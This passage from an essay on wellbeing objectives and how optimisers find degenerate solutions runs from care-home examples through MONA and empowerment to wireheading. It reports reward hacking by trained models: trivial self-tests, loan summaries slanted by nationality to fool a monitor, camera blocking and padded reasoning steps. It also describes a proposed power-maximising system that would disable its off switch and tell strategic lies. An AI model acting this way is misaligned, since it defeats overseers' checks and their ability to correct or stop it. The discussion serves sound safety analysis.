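Here Z(*a*) is what her preferences would be after action *a*, and Z(*ā*) is what they would be after some default action. The system still responds to her tastes but gains nothing by changing them. This is close to the "natural shifts" objective that Carroll and colleagues compare with seven others.

In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10 points. A path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, however, it takes the short path and has no reason to help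 them out.

They also tested the method on a simulated recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. The method slowed the drift in users' preferences with little loss of accuracy. Preferences still drifted because the simulated users grew more interested in whatever they saw, and even random recommendations changed their preferences somewhat. The method is therefore safe only where unintended influence does little harm. It also depends on an estimate of what would have happened under the default action, and experiments generally cannot provide that estimate.

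Care homes pose a further problem because good care should improve how residents feel, whereas a recommender can do its job without trying to change users' preferences. If the owner cut every path through residents' feelings, the assistant would lose its incentive to comfort a bereaved resident along with its incentive to sedate her. The owner would have to decide in advance which paths are legitimate, cutting the one from drugs to mood and keeping the one from company to mood.

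### Approving one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, limit how far ahead a system can profit from its actions. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for the rewards that follow it, so a system can learn to prepare now for a trick that pays off much later. A MONA agent gets credit only for its current step:

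Ordinary training: reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: reward now + overseer's approval

The approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be, made without seeing how it turned out. The agent can still learn long plans, but only plans whose steps make sense to the overseer. Suppose the care-home assistant could lower residents' expectations with six months of discouraging remarks. Under ordinary training, the first remark would get some of the credit for the eventual survey score. Under MONA, the remark would earn nothing unless the overseer thought it was good for the resident.

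In the first of three experiments, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An automatic judge rewarded correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole problem. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. When the task was to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA model received the same rewards for each step and wrote a program that sorted lists. It earned a lower score in training but did better on hidden tests.

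In the second experiment, the model had to summarise each loan application without the applicant's nationality and then make a decision from the summary alone, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision and the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A match scored 1 point and a miss scored −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinarily trained model beat that limit by slanting the tone of its summaries according to nationality, and the monitor did not detect this. The MONA model scored close to the 0.4 limit.

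In the third experiment, an agent on a small grid had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it saw a box go in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then score by pushing both in. Using the project's published data, Heath (2026) confirmed in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that ordinary training led to this trick 91.5% of the time. Training with MONA never did, and the agent completed the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

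In both language-model experiments, ordinary training included rewards for good steps, and the model cheated anyway. A system rewarded for both its steps and the final result can look for steps that the judge rates highly but that also set up a later trick. Adding a few process checks to an outcome score may therefore protect people less than it seems to.

MONA cannot prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as flattering a user. It also depends on keeping results out of the approval. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the loan decision that a fixed copy of the model would reach from the summary, the hidden use of nationality returned. MONA also needs an overseer with good judgment. The camera experiment calculated approval from a policy already known to behave well. Heath replaced this with a judge that had to learn from examples, and the best agent never cheated but completed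 the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. He points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat, and his training runs were hundreds of times shorter than the originals.

### Antibiotics within four hours

Medicare's quality standards for American hospitals included a process score, the time to a pneumonia patient's first dose of antibiotics, because many doctors believed that patients did better if they were treated quickly. In 2004 the limit dropped from eight hours after arrival to four, according to NEJM Clinician, and hospitals' scores became public. The time of a dose is easy to record, and scoring it doesn't require measuring the patient's recovery.

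It is harder to tell whether a patient has pneumonia than to check when antibiotics were given. *Reporting Hospitals’ Antibiotic Timing in Pneumonia* (2009) describes the score as the share of patients discharged with a pneumonia diagnosis who had received antibiotics within four hours. The score excluded patients who turned out to have something else. Suppose 100 people arrive with coughs and fevers, and 60 of them have pneumonia. If doctors wait for test results, they might treat 45 of the 60 in time and score 75%. If they give everyone antibiotics on arrival, they score 100%, and the 40 unnecessary courses do not lower the score.

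Two studies of individual hospitals found signs of this. Kanwar, Brar and colleagues (2007), in *Misdiagnosis of community-acquired pneumonia and inappropriate utilization of antibiotics*, compared patients admitted with a pneumonia diagnosis in early 2003 and early 2005. The share who received antibiotics within four hours rose from 53.8% to 65.8%, but the share whose final diagnosis was pneumonia fell from 75.9% to 58.9%. The average patient also received more antibiotics, and the death rate did not change significantly. Welker, Huston and McCue (2008), in *Antibiotic timing and errors in diagnosing pneumonia*, found that when the limit fell from eight hours to four, the odds that a patient admitted with a pneumonia diagnosis met the criteria for it fell by 39%. The average wait for the first dose fell only from 167 minutes to 158.

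The national data were more reassuring. *Reporting Hospitals' Antibiotic Timing in Pneumonia* examined 13,042 emergency visits by adults with breathing problems between 2001 and 2005. After public reporting began, pneumonia diagnoses rose from 10% to 11% of visits and antibiotic use rose from 34% to 35%, but neither change was statistically significant. Hospitals with high scores differed from the others mainly in seeing all their patients sooner, which is a real improvement.

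The survey is better evidence of how widespread the harm was than data from two hospitals, but it could not show whether each diagnosis was correct. It also tested the effect of publishing scores, and paying hospitals for their scores may have a stronger effect. The study cites research on hospitals that received such bonuses, which found that those with higher scores gave more antibiotics to patients with heart failure or asthma. The four-hour rule probably did harm in some places without changing emergency care across the country.

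The bodies that set the standard extended the limit to six hours and excluded patients whose diagnosis was uncertain. The Infectious Diseases Society of America dropped the time limit. *Electronic Clinical Quality Measures of Antibiotic Use in Hospitalized Adults* describes two newer process measures that score overuse instead, such as continuing antibiotics beyond five days without good reason.

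Defenders of process scoring can fairly reply that the rule scored the wrong thing. Good practice is to work out what is wrong with the patient and then treat it promptly, and the rule measured only speed. But defenders of outcome scoring make the same kind of reply when a survival rate goes wrong. A process score is also a measure, so Goodhart's law applies to it too. The advantage of the process score in this case was that doctors could see exactly what the rule pushed them to do. They objected quickly, and the limit had changed by mid-2008.

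### Steps performed for show

AI systems find similar gaps in step scores. In *ScalePRM* (2025), part of the reward was the share of steps that a judge marked correct, and some models split simple operations into many tiny steps. A solution with one mistake in four steps scores 75%, but padding it to twenty steps with no new mistakes raises the score to 95%. Under a different formula, models put the whole solution into a single step and scored 1 out of 1. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) reports both behaviors in other studies, with no improvement in the answers. *Stop Summation* (2025) describes a model that learned to produce "thinking" steps instead of steps that solved the problem.

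*When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a video-editing agent that earned rewards for good habits such as inspecting the footage. Late in training, it kept gathering evidence and often stopped before producing a final result. Its process score rose while its outcome score fell.

People do this too. A hospital scored on whether it discusses palliative care with families could have counted the ten-minute conversation with Andrea Young. A care home can get a signature on every consent form from residents who do not understand what they are signing.

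Better scoring reduces the reward for such performances. *Stop Summation* scores a chain of reasoning by its weakest step, so adding steps doesn't raise the score. The video-editing researchers reduced the weight on process to zero partway through training, and the agent then did about as well as one trained only on results. But that remedy requires a final result that the designers can trust. In a care home, an inspector could instead ask residents to explain what they agreed to, which is harder to fake than a signature.

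Fixed limits have an advantage over scores here. A home that is forbidden to drug people without their consent can still hide a violation, but it has no reason to make a show of doing more than the rule requires, because it would earn no extra credit.

### When every step was correct

A home can also follow good procedures sincerely and get bad results. Suppose the staff offer a resident a walk every day at two o'clock and record her answer. She always refuses because her knees hurt after lunch, and nobody thinks to ask her in the morning. The staff have followed the procedure, so nobody has to answer for her loneliness. A manager scored on residents' wellbeing would at least have to explain the low number.

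MONA has this weakness by design. If the overseer wrongly believes that long bed rest helps people recover from falls, the assistant keeps earning approval for prescribing it, regardless of how the patients do. The assistant would also be unlikely to discover anything like AlphaGo's Move 37, because the overseer would have to recognize the move's merit beforehand. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limitation. They did not recommend MONA for early 2025 systems, but proposed it for future systems whose plans people could not reliably evaluate.

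One reply is that somebody can be answerable for the procedure itself. Donabedian expected researchers to use outcomes to find out which steps work, and whoever sets the rules can revise them and explain why, as committees that appraise new drugs do. The care home could review its procedures once a year against residents' health and survey answers. But the more directly results determine which steps earn approval, the more reason the assistant has to manipulate the results. A yearly review by outsiders gives it fewer chances to do so than a weekly score, though it also leaves a bad procedure in place for longer.

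Defenders of side constraints reply more simply that the constraints limit what anyone may do to people while pursuing a good result, and were never meant to guarantee one. The home still needs a goal, and the assistant can still choose a poor way to reach it within the limits. It might offer a weekly class on accepting the limitations of old age, describe it honestly and let residents leave whenever they like. Reported wellbeing could rise towards the 7.0 that came from teaching residents to expect less, and an inspector would find no broken rule. Some people would welcome the class. Others would object that the residents can do no more with their days than before, and showing that the staff behaved properly would not answer this objection.

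## The view that people's capabilities should be the target

A class on accepting old age could leave residents more satisfied without giving them anything more to do. Because people can learn to be content with very little, Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum would measure capabilities rather than satisfaction. Capabilities are the things a person is really able to do or be, such as going outside or seeing friends, whether or not she chooses them.

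A person's functionings are what she actually does or is. Al-Janabi (2017), in *Do capability and functioning differ?*, recounts Sen's example of a starving person and a fasting person. Both may be equally undernourished, but the fasting person could eat, and most people would say she is better off. Nussbaum adds that people can have good reasons to turn down leisure, food or sex. Care home staff would have a reason to bring in residents who hate dancing if the home's score depended on how many attended the Tuesday dance, but not if it depended on how many could attend. Nussbaum also argues that a government cannot make anyone play or love, and can only provide the opportunity.

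A capability score does not take into account how people came to have their options, so it is still an outcome-only objective and may invite degenerate solutions of its own.

### Asking people what they are able to do

Health economists measure capabilities mainly with a family of questionnaires called ICECAP. The adult version, ICECAP-A, covers five capabilities: stability (being able to feel settled and secure), attachment (love, friendship and support), autonomy (being independent), achievement (achieving and progressing) and enjoyment. People choose one of four levels for each.

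Flynn, Huynh and colleagues (2013), in *Scoring the Icecap-A Capability Instrument. Estimation of a UK General Population Tariff*, worked out how much each level of each capability should count. They showed 413 British adults descriptions of imaginary lives, each with one level of every capability, and asked them to pick the best and worst feature of each life. They then used a statistical model to turn the choices into weights, which add up to 0 for no capability and 1 for full capability.

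| Capability | Lowest level | Second | Third | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability | −0.001 | 0.101 | 0.192 | 0.222 |
| Attachment | −0.024 | 0.096 | 0.189 | 0.228 |
| Autonomy | 0.006 | 0.084 | 0.156 | 0.188 |
| Achievement | 0.021 | 0.091 | 0.159 | 0.181 |
| Enjoyment | −0.003 | 0.069 | 0.154 | 0.181 |

If a wheelchair lets a resident who was independent in only a few things become independent in many, her score rises by 0.072, even if her health stays the same. Going from there to complete independence would add only 0.032, so under these weights gains count for more when they go to people who can do little.

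On ICECAP-A, a measure of capability, Flynn and colleagues treat a dead person as having no capability, which scores 0, and no living person can score less. A resident's death therefore cannot raise a care home's total, as long as the home keeps counting her after she dies. *Quality of life in older adults following a hip fracture* reports that the Australian weights for the EQ-5D, a health questionnaire, do fall below 0, to as low as −0.217.

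The questionnaire still relies on what people report, so staff could coach the answers. Some researchers also doubt that people know what they are capable of. ICECAP-O, the version for older people, has a further weakness in its attachment question. The top answer is "I can have all of the love and friendship that I want", which *Rescaling quality of life values from discrete choice experiments* values at 0.254, compared with 0.134 for having only "a little" of what one wants. A lonely resident's score could therefore rise by 0.12 if they stopped wanting visitors. ICECAP-A avoids this problem by asking about "a lot" of love, friendship and support, without mentioning wants. But its stability question is about being able to *feel* settled, and staff might talk a resident into feeling that way.

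### Who draws up the list

Nussbaum defends a list of ten central capabilities, including bodily health, reasoning and play, that every government should secure. Sen thinks people should draw up lists for particular contexts, as *The Relative Impacts of Disease on Health Status and Capability Wellbeing* explains. A fixed list makes it harder for a government to drop capabilities from the list when it fails to provide them. Sen's approach allows a list to reflect what the people it covers care about, but somebody has to decide whom to ask.

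The designers of ICECAP-A interviewed 36 members of the British public about what mattered in their lives and another 18 about the wording, according to *A longitudinal assessment of the responsiveness of the ICECAP-A*. The answers depend partly on local culture. *Are Quality-Adjusted Life Years a Good Proxy Measure of Individual Capabilities?* notes, for instance, that autonomy partly reflects a wish not to be a liability to others. People who expect to live with their children in old age might not list it. Researchers in China replaced "love/friendship" with "kindness" in their version. Even so, *Capability wellbeing of parents caring for children with rare diseases* had to score Chinese parents with the British weights, because nobody had produced Chinese ones.

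Adaptation can also affect the weights. Flynn and colleagues found that lonelier people gave less weight to attachment and more to stability and autonomy. It is unclear from their data whether the loneliness or the difference in weights came first, but if loneliness leads people to value company less, a score based on a survey of lonely people would undervalue company.

Outsiders who judge people's capabilities may underestimate what disabled people can do. In *Perceptions of the impact of disability and impairment*, Bray, Edwards and colleagues (2019) asked 151 psychology students to rate their own capability, which averaged 0.85, and then to rate it as if they had a physical or sensory impairment, which averaged 0.68. Bray and colleagues argue that people who imagine a disability think about the shock of acquiring it and overlook how people adjust. Some of that adjustment is a real gain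 in capability, since a person who has used a wheelchair for ten years can do things with it that a beginner can't. The students were a convenience sample filling in a questionnaire designed for older people, so the size of the gap means little.

### Empowerment

Computer scientists can measure options without a list of valuable activities. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) studies empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions can affect what it later perceives. It suggests that more sugar for a bacterium, higher status for a chimpanzee and more money for a person all bring more options, so a general drive towards options might guide behaviour where no specific drive exists.

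*Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* gives the formula for looking *n* steps ahead:

Empowerment = max I(S_{t+n}; A_t, …, A_{t+n−1})

Here the A terms are the agent's actions, S is what it senses afterwards, and I is mutual information, the number of bits you learn about one from knowing the other. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions. If four buttons open four different doors, empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits, but it falls to 0 if all four open the same door.

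Klyubin and colleagues proposed empowerment as a drive for an agent's own behaviour. Other researchers later asked whether an AI system could help people by raising *their* empowerment. Such a system would not need information about what anyone wants, so it would avoid much of the trouble with preferences. Heitzig and Potham like the idea but object to the formula, because it leaves out goals and human mistakes and provides no way to combine several people's scores.

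### Counting the goals a person can reach

Heitzig and Potham replace empowerment with a measure of human power based on Sen's approach. For each possible goal *g*, the system estimates C_g, the chance that the person would attain it if she tried, with a discount for delay. The estimate comes from a model of how people with that goal behave, including their errors and what they expect of others. Her individual power, in bits, is

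I = log₂ Σ C_g²

where the sum covers all the goals she might have, whether or not she has them now. Leaving out the discount, some cases work out as follows.

| Situation | Sum of squares | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Eight goals, each certain if she tries | 8 | 3 bits |
| Four goals certain, four with a chance of one half | 4 + 4 × ¼ = 5 | 2.32 bits |
| Sedated, with only one attainable state | 1 | 0 bits |

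The sedated person gets the lowest score, however calm she feels. Squaring the chances gives reliable options extra weight. Without the squaring, the second person would have 2.58 bits.

Other exponents above 1 would also favour reliability, but Heitzig and Potham give a reason for choosing 2. Suppose a person's day can turn out in four ways. If she can choose which one happens, her score is 2 bits. If one outcome is certain whatever she does, her score is 0. If the outcome is random, each has a probability of 1/4, and her score is log₂(4 × 1/16), or −2 bits. An exponent of 2 therefore puts complete control and complete randomness equally far from zero.

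The measure therefore also rewards predictability without control. Replacing the random day with a fixed one raises her score from −2 to 0, although she has no say in either. Heitzig and Potham's full model keeps individual scores from going below zero by requiring the person's present state to satisfy at least one possible goal. That adds 1 to the sum of squares, but fixing the future still raises the score, from 0.32 to 1 bit. A care home could get a similar gain from a rigid timetable, though giving residents a real choice would raise the score more.

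The score also depends on how finely the designer divides up the goals. Suppose a resident can walk in the garden or watch any of 16 television channels, and each counts as one goal. She has log₂ 17, or 4.09 bits. If the home locks the garden and adds two channels, she has log₂ 18, or 4.17 bits, so her score rises even though she has lost the garden. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the choice of goals allows distortion and manipulation. They suggest deriving the goals from the states in the system's own model of the world instead of a separate list. But somebody, or the training process, still determines how finely that model divides gardens and channels, which is much the same issue that Nussbaum and Sen dispute.

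### When somebody dies or is born

To combine several people's scores, Heitzig and Potham use

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where the sum covers all the people and ξ sets how strongly the score favours those with less power. With ξ = 1, two people with 3 bits and 1 bit have a group score of −log₂(1/8 + 1/2), or 0.68. Giving the weaker person another bit raises it to 1.42, while giving it to the stronger raises it only to 0.83. No amount of extra power for the stronger person could lift the group score above 1. This should discourage a system from helping a few people at everyone else's expense.

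But the formula works very differently when the number of people changes. The following check, which is not in Heitzig and Potham's paper, keeps ξ at 1.

| What happens | Sum | Group score |
|---|---|---|
| Both people live, with 3 bits and 1 bit | 0.625 | 0.68 |
| The weaker dies and still counts, with 0 bits | 1.125 | −0.17 |
| The weaker dies and leaves the count | 0.125 | 3.00 |
| Both live, and a third person arrives with 1 bit | 1.125 | −0.17 |

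If the score excludes the dead, nothing raises it more than killing the weaker person. This is the same loophole as moving the unhappiest residents out of the care home. In the last row, a newcomer with 1 bit lowers the score exactly as much as the weaker person's death does when the dead still count.

The result for newcomers follows from one of Heitzig and Potham's axioms, that adding a person with unlimited power should leave the score unchanged. Adding anyone with less power must then lower it. The problem does not arise within their formal model because it has a fixed set of people. They say only that population ethics, and the question of who counts as human, are likely to cause difficulties "in very large contexts", but the difficulty appears in the check with two people.

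Counting the dead at 0 bits removes the reward for killing, but births need a separate rule. If the score counted a future child at 0 bits before her birth, her being born with 1 bit would raise the score from −0.70 to −0.17, which would reward the system for bringing about more births. The capability approach does not settle which possible people to count, so the designer has to decide.

### How such a system would behave

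Heitzig and Potham's system combines the group's power at each future moment into a long-term score, giving later moments less weight. The score falls when power is uneven over time or uncertain. The system usually picks actions with high scores, but not always the highest, because the measure almost certainly misses some things that matter about power. Heitzig and Potham then worked out what the system would do in several small examples.

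It would limit how many options it offers. People choose less accurately from a long list, so each added option makes the others harder to attain. With the exponent at 2, the best number of options is about e^β − 1, where β measures how reliably the person picks what she wants. That is about six options for β = 2 and about 19 for β = 3.

The system would also sometimes ask for confirmation. Suppose a person gives the wrong instruction 10% of the time and each step of delay multiplies the value of success by 0.99. If the system obeys immediately, her discounted chance of getting what she wants is 0.89. Asking her to confirm once raises it to 0.96, but asking a second time lowers it slightly.

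Its response to being switched off is more worrying. The system would usually let people pause it but would disable a button that destroyed it, because destruction would permanently remove its help. In one simulation, where its help raised a person's power from 90 bits to 100, it left even the pause button working only if the chance of her pressing it was below about 1 in 11 at each opportunity. When power levels are high, the highest chance of pausing it accepts is roughly one divided by the number of bits it adds, so that chance falls as people rely on it more.

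This objective does not guarantee honesty either. Telling people the truth usually helps them reach their goals, so the system would normally inform a patient's family. But Heitzig and Potham expect that it might give people false beliefs about one another when those beliefs help them coordinate. They suggest subtracting a penalty for such false beliefs, but the system would still lie when the gain in power exceeded the penalty.

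They also admit that the system might gain more power for itself than for anyone it helps, for example by doing research that only it can understand. They doubt whether this is a problem as long as human power rises too. People who worry about losing control of AI systems would disagree, particularly if the system can also disable its off switch.

### Assistants that try to empower people

Heitzig and Potham analysed their measure only in theory, but other researchers have tested assistants trained on the older idea of empowerment. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to write the obvious parts of a computer program and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make. They took existing programs, used a language model to estimate how predictable each continuation was, and kept the longest continuation whose probability stayed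 above a threshold. The assistant learned to write text of that length. They reasoned that typing predictable text gives a programmer little influence over the result, so the assistant should type it and leave the decisions to her.

Eighteen people tried this assistant and an untrained version with a length limit on its suggestions, without knowing which was which, and 78% said they preferred the trained one. Participants accepted 8.1% of the trained assistant's suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other's, and later deleted less of what they had accepted from it. The trained assistant also made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person compared with 333, and they were about half as long, so some people may have preferred it just because it interrupted them less. In simulations with another language model acting as the programmer, the trained assistant also led to many more correct programs.

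These results support the modest claim that an assistant can be useful without working out its user's goals. Ellis and colleagues tested this claim only on competition-style programming problems, and each person used each assistant for 15 minutes, which is too short to show whether people become more capable programmers or lose the habit of writing the easy parts themselves.

Helping one person can also leave someone else with fewer options. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) give the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps booking scarce meeting rooms for a manager, so the rest of the team cannot meet. They simulated a user, a bystander and an assistant in a five-by-five grid, where the user and bystander each tried to reach goals past walls and movable boxes. One kind of assistant learned to raise the user's empowerment, and another learned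 to help the user reach an inferred goal. They then checked whether the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

| What the assistant can do | Layouts where empowering the user disempowers the bystander | Layouts where pursuing the user's goal does so |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
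| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Some of the harm came from obstruction. In one layout, an assistant that could only push boxes ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the game. In another, the bystander began boxed into a corner, and the assistant left the box there because moving it would not help the user. Once the assistant could freeze people, the version pursuing the user's goal repeatedly froze the bystander when they came near. Yang and colleagues suggest that it treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowering version assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to stop them.

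The experiment shows that an assistant can take away a bystander's options without being given that as an objective. But the percentages do not estimate how often this would happen in an office or a care home, because the grids are tiny, the layouts are designed so that the user starts where boxes can trap them, and the empowerment estimate covers only the next three steps.

The obvious remedy is to count the bystander's empowerment too. Yang and colleagues tried this in 110 further layouts. In 106 of them, an assistant that empowered only the user disempowered the bystander. When the assistant's objective was the sum of both people's empowerment, the bystander gained in 52% of those 106 layouts and saw no significant change in the rest, but the user did worse at reaching goals. Heitzig and Potham's group score would protect the bystander more strongly when the bystander has less power, but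 the user would presumably lose more.

### Unused options and dependence

A home can provide options that nobody uses. Suppose the garden is open all day and a lonely resident never goes out. The home still gets full credit for the garden on a capability score, even if she would have gone out and enjoyed it with some encouragement.

Al-Janabi, who helped to develop ICECAP-A, studied how common such gaps are. He asked relatives of people who had had meningitis what they could do and what they did in each of the questionnaire's five areas of life. Of the 895 who answered every question, 34% said they did less than they could in at least one area, most often achievement. People with degrees reported more gaps, perhaps because they had more freedom to choose. People in poor health also reported more, but they may have been remembering what they could do before they fell ill. He did not ask for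 reasons, so the results cannot distinguish people who chose to do less from those who were held back.

Sen's defenders can reply that the fasting person also leaves an option unused, and nobody should force her to eat. Heitzig and Potham's measure partly meets the objection, because it estimates whether a person would succeed if she tried. The garden adds little to the resident's power if she cannot manage the steps, but it counts in full if she can manage them and does not want to go. A seventeenth television channel that she will never watch also counts in full.

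Heitzig and Potham suggest that a system could learn which goals people actually have and give those more weight. This would make the score less sensitive to useless options, but it would also bring back the problem of adaptive preferences, since the system would stop giving weight to the garden for a resident who had given up on going out.

Dependence on the assistant is harder to see in the score. An assistant that does everything for a resident may greatly increase what she can achieve while she loses the ability to do it alone. Heitzig and Potham propose making the system assume that it may break down. Suppose one style of help lets her attain eight goals with the assistant but only two without it, and another lets her attain six with it and four without. If the assumed chance of failure is zero, the assistant picks the first. If all the exponents in the group and long-term scores are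 1 and there is only one future moment to consider, it switches to the second when the assumed chance of failure exceeds one in seven. The designer of a very reliable assistant would therefore have to exaggerate its failure rate to get the second style, and decide by how much.

Some options are dangerous to have. Heitzig and Potham expect their system to give people the means to harm themselves only if it predicts that they most probably won't, and to be even more careful with the means to harm others. This caution is sensible for a loaded gun, but it means the system judges what people may safely choose.

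Suppose a resident asks for a drug that would keep her blissfully happy for the rest of her life but leave her unable to do anything else. The system might well agree to a dose that wore off by morning, since she would lose only an evening's options. A permanent dose would reduce her power to 0, so the system would have a strong reason to refuse, even if she understood the consequences and never changed her mind. A hedonist would say that the system was denying her the best life available in order to preserve options she has no use for.

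## Whether maximal pleasure is a failure at all

The resident who asks for permanent bliss is a hard case for the claim that wireheading is a degenerate solution. If the objective is meant to make people feel as good as possible, Bostrom's electrodes achieve that completely. They fail only if the objective was meant to promote something that pleasure usually accompanies, such as friendship or a life the person would choose.

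Hedonists can still oppose most real drugs and implants, because these wear off, shorten lives or leave people miserable between doses. A lasting pleasure without these harms would be harder for them to oppose. Experiments can help show whether direct brain stimulation feels good. Whether feeling good is enough is a question about value, and most of the evidence on it comes from people's responses to imagined scenarios.

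### Electrodes in rats and people

In 1953 James Olds and Peter Milner, at McGill University, noticed that rats with an electrode in the septal area of the brain kept returning to the spot where they had received a pulse of current. When given a lever that switched on the current, the rats learned to press it. Later experimenters put electrodes in the lateral hypothalamus, a region that helps to control feeding and other drives. Those rats pressed the lever thousands of times an hour for days. They crossed electrified grids to reach it, enduring stronger shocks than they would for food. When food and stimulation were both available for only a short time each day, some rats chose the lever until they starved.

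Other findings fit less well with the idea that the rats were in bliss. In a 48-hour test, rats with hypothalamic electrodes pressed until they were exhausted, but rats with electrodes further forward in the brain slowed sharply after four to eight hours. Rats often pressed slowly at the start of a session until they received a free pulse. Animals that worked to start the current often also worked to stop it.

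The human evidence comes from a handful of patients, and ethicists have harshly criticised the early experiments. In 1972 the American psychiatrist Robert Heath described a man known as B-19, who reported pleasure, alertness and warmth, and protested whenever staff took the stimulation device away, "pleading to self-stimulate just a few more times". A 1986 case report describes a woman with an electrode implanted for chronic pain, which she could control at home. She spent whole days using it, neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed an open sore on the finger she used to adjust the current. At times she begged her family to limit her access to the device, then demanded it back.

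### Wanting without liking

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes "wanting", the pull towards a reward, from "liking", the pleasure of getting it. The two normally go together. But Williams (2026) notes in *Do bots feel bad?*, a review of evidence about AI systems, that research on mammals suggests one can occur without the other and that they depend on different brain networks and chemical messengers.

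Berridge judges how much rats like a taste from their faces. A rat licks its lips when it tastes sugar and gapes when it tastes something bitter, much as a human baby does. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in motivation, stop seeking food, but they still lick their lips if someone puts sugar on their tongues. In 1991 Berridge and Elliot Valenstein made rats eat more by electrically stimulating the lateral hypothalamus, but the rats' faces showed no extra pleasure at the taste of sugar, and some signs of dislike increased.

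Lever-pressing is therefore good evidence of wanting but poor evidence of pleasure. The woman who begged her family to limit her access to the current may have wanted it intensely but enjoyed it little. An optimiser that scored people's wellbeing by their choices would rate her days as excellent. Even a hedonist could call this outcome a failure, since it would have produced little pleasure.

This does not show that lasting, intense pleasure is impossible. B-19 said he felt pleasure, and Berridge's own research has found small areas of the brain where drugs increase the signs of liking. A more careful optimiser would look for those areas.

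Philosophers also disagree about what pleasure is. The paper *AI Wellbeing* (2025) cites Ben Bramble's observation that most philosophers of wellbeing favour attitudinal theories, on which a sensation is pleasant because of the person's attitude to it. In the simplest version, that attitude is wanting the sensation to continue. The woman's stimulation would then count as pleasant for as long as she wanted more of it, whatever it felt like. Her case is a reason to doubt that version, or at least to specify a different kind of wanting.

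### The experience machine

Nozick assumed these doubts away. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while they floated in a tank and believed it was all real. If experiences are all that matter, nobody has a reason to refuse the more pleasant life in the machine. Nozick thought people do have reasons to refuse, and concluded that other things must matter too.

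Nozick gave three reasons for not plugging into the experience machine. People want to do certain things, not just to experience doing them. They want to be a certain kind of person, whereas someone in a tank is an "indeterminate blob", neither brave nor kind. They also want contact with a reality that other people did not design. All three reasons count more heavily against Bostrom's electrodes, which would not give people even the illusion of having a friend.

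Hedonists usually reply that people dislike giving up the life they have, whichever life it is. The psychologist Joshua Greene reverses the choice to show this. You wake in a white room in the year 2659, and a technician explains that your whole life has been a program you selected forty years ago. You can return to it and forget the interruption, or leave for good. People who would never connect to the experience machine may hesitate to leave it.

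In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard told 72 American undergraduates that they were already in Nozick's machine and asked whether they wanted to disconnect. He told some of them nothing about their real lives, some that they were prisoners in a maximum-security prison, and some that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco. In 2017 Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven compared the machine with a pill that provides experiences and another that improves a person's abilities. In 2021 Kelly Inglis asked about a future in which everybody is connected to a machine that produces pure pleasure, with no simulated life.

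| Question | Share saying yes |
|---|---|
| De Brigard: stay connected, knowing nothing about your real life? | 46% |
| De Brigard: stay connected, if you are really a prisoner? | 87% |
| De Brigard: stay connected, if you are really a rich artist in Monaco? | 50% |
| Hindriks and Douven: connect to the machine? | 29% |
| Hindriks and Douven: take the experience pill? | 53% |
| Hindriks and Douven: take the pill that improves your abilities? | 89% |
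| Inglis: is universal pure pleasure a good future? | 5.3% |

If contact with reality mattered most to people, nearly everyone offered a real life in Monaco should have left the machine, but half stayed. Attachment to the familiar seems to explain part of Nozick's result, but it can't explain all of it, because 54% of those who knew nothing about their real lives gave up a familiar life for an unknown one. The samples were also tiny. The percentages are consistent with three groups of 24 people, in which case the first and third rows differ by one person.

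In 2014, Dan Weijers tried to remove the influence of both the status quo and self-interest. He described a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and asked which life would be better for the stranger from now on. Answers were fairly evenly divided, and Weijers concluded that this version gives no strong evidence for or against the view that only experiences matter. He also found that people worry about things the story rules out, such as the machine breaking down.

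Both pills are artificial, yet far more people would take the one that improves what they can do. Their objection to the other therefore seems to concern what a person's life would contain after taking it, and is unlikely to be that its effects come from a pill. A better measure of outcomes could include what a life contains. Inglis's result is harder to interpret, because respondents may have been thinking about who would maintain the machines or about the end of human history.

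Together, the surveys make Nozick's argument look weaker, but they give little support to hedonism. A hedonist can reply that most people are wrong about what is good for them. However, people can decline Nozick's machine, whereas Bostrom's AI acts without their consent. An optimiser that acted on the hedonist's view in this way would override the stated wishes of a large share of the people it was built to help.

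### Hens bred blind

An optimiser can also raise a welfare score by changing who is there to be scored. In crowded sheds, hens peck at one another and pull out feathers. The philosopher Paul Thompson wrote in 2008 about hens that are blind from birth and seem to suffer less from the crowding. Suppose sighted hens score 6 out of 10 for distress in a crowded shed and 3 with twice the space, while blind hens score 3 in the crowded shed. A farmer scored on distress gets the same result from switching to blind hens as from doubling the space, and can keep twice as many birds by switching.

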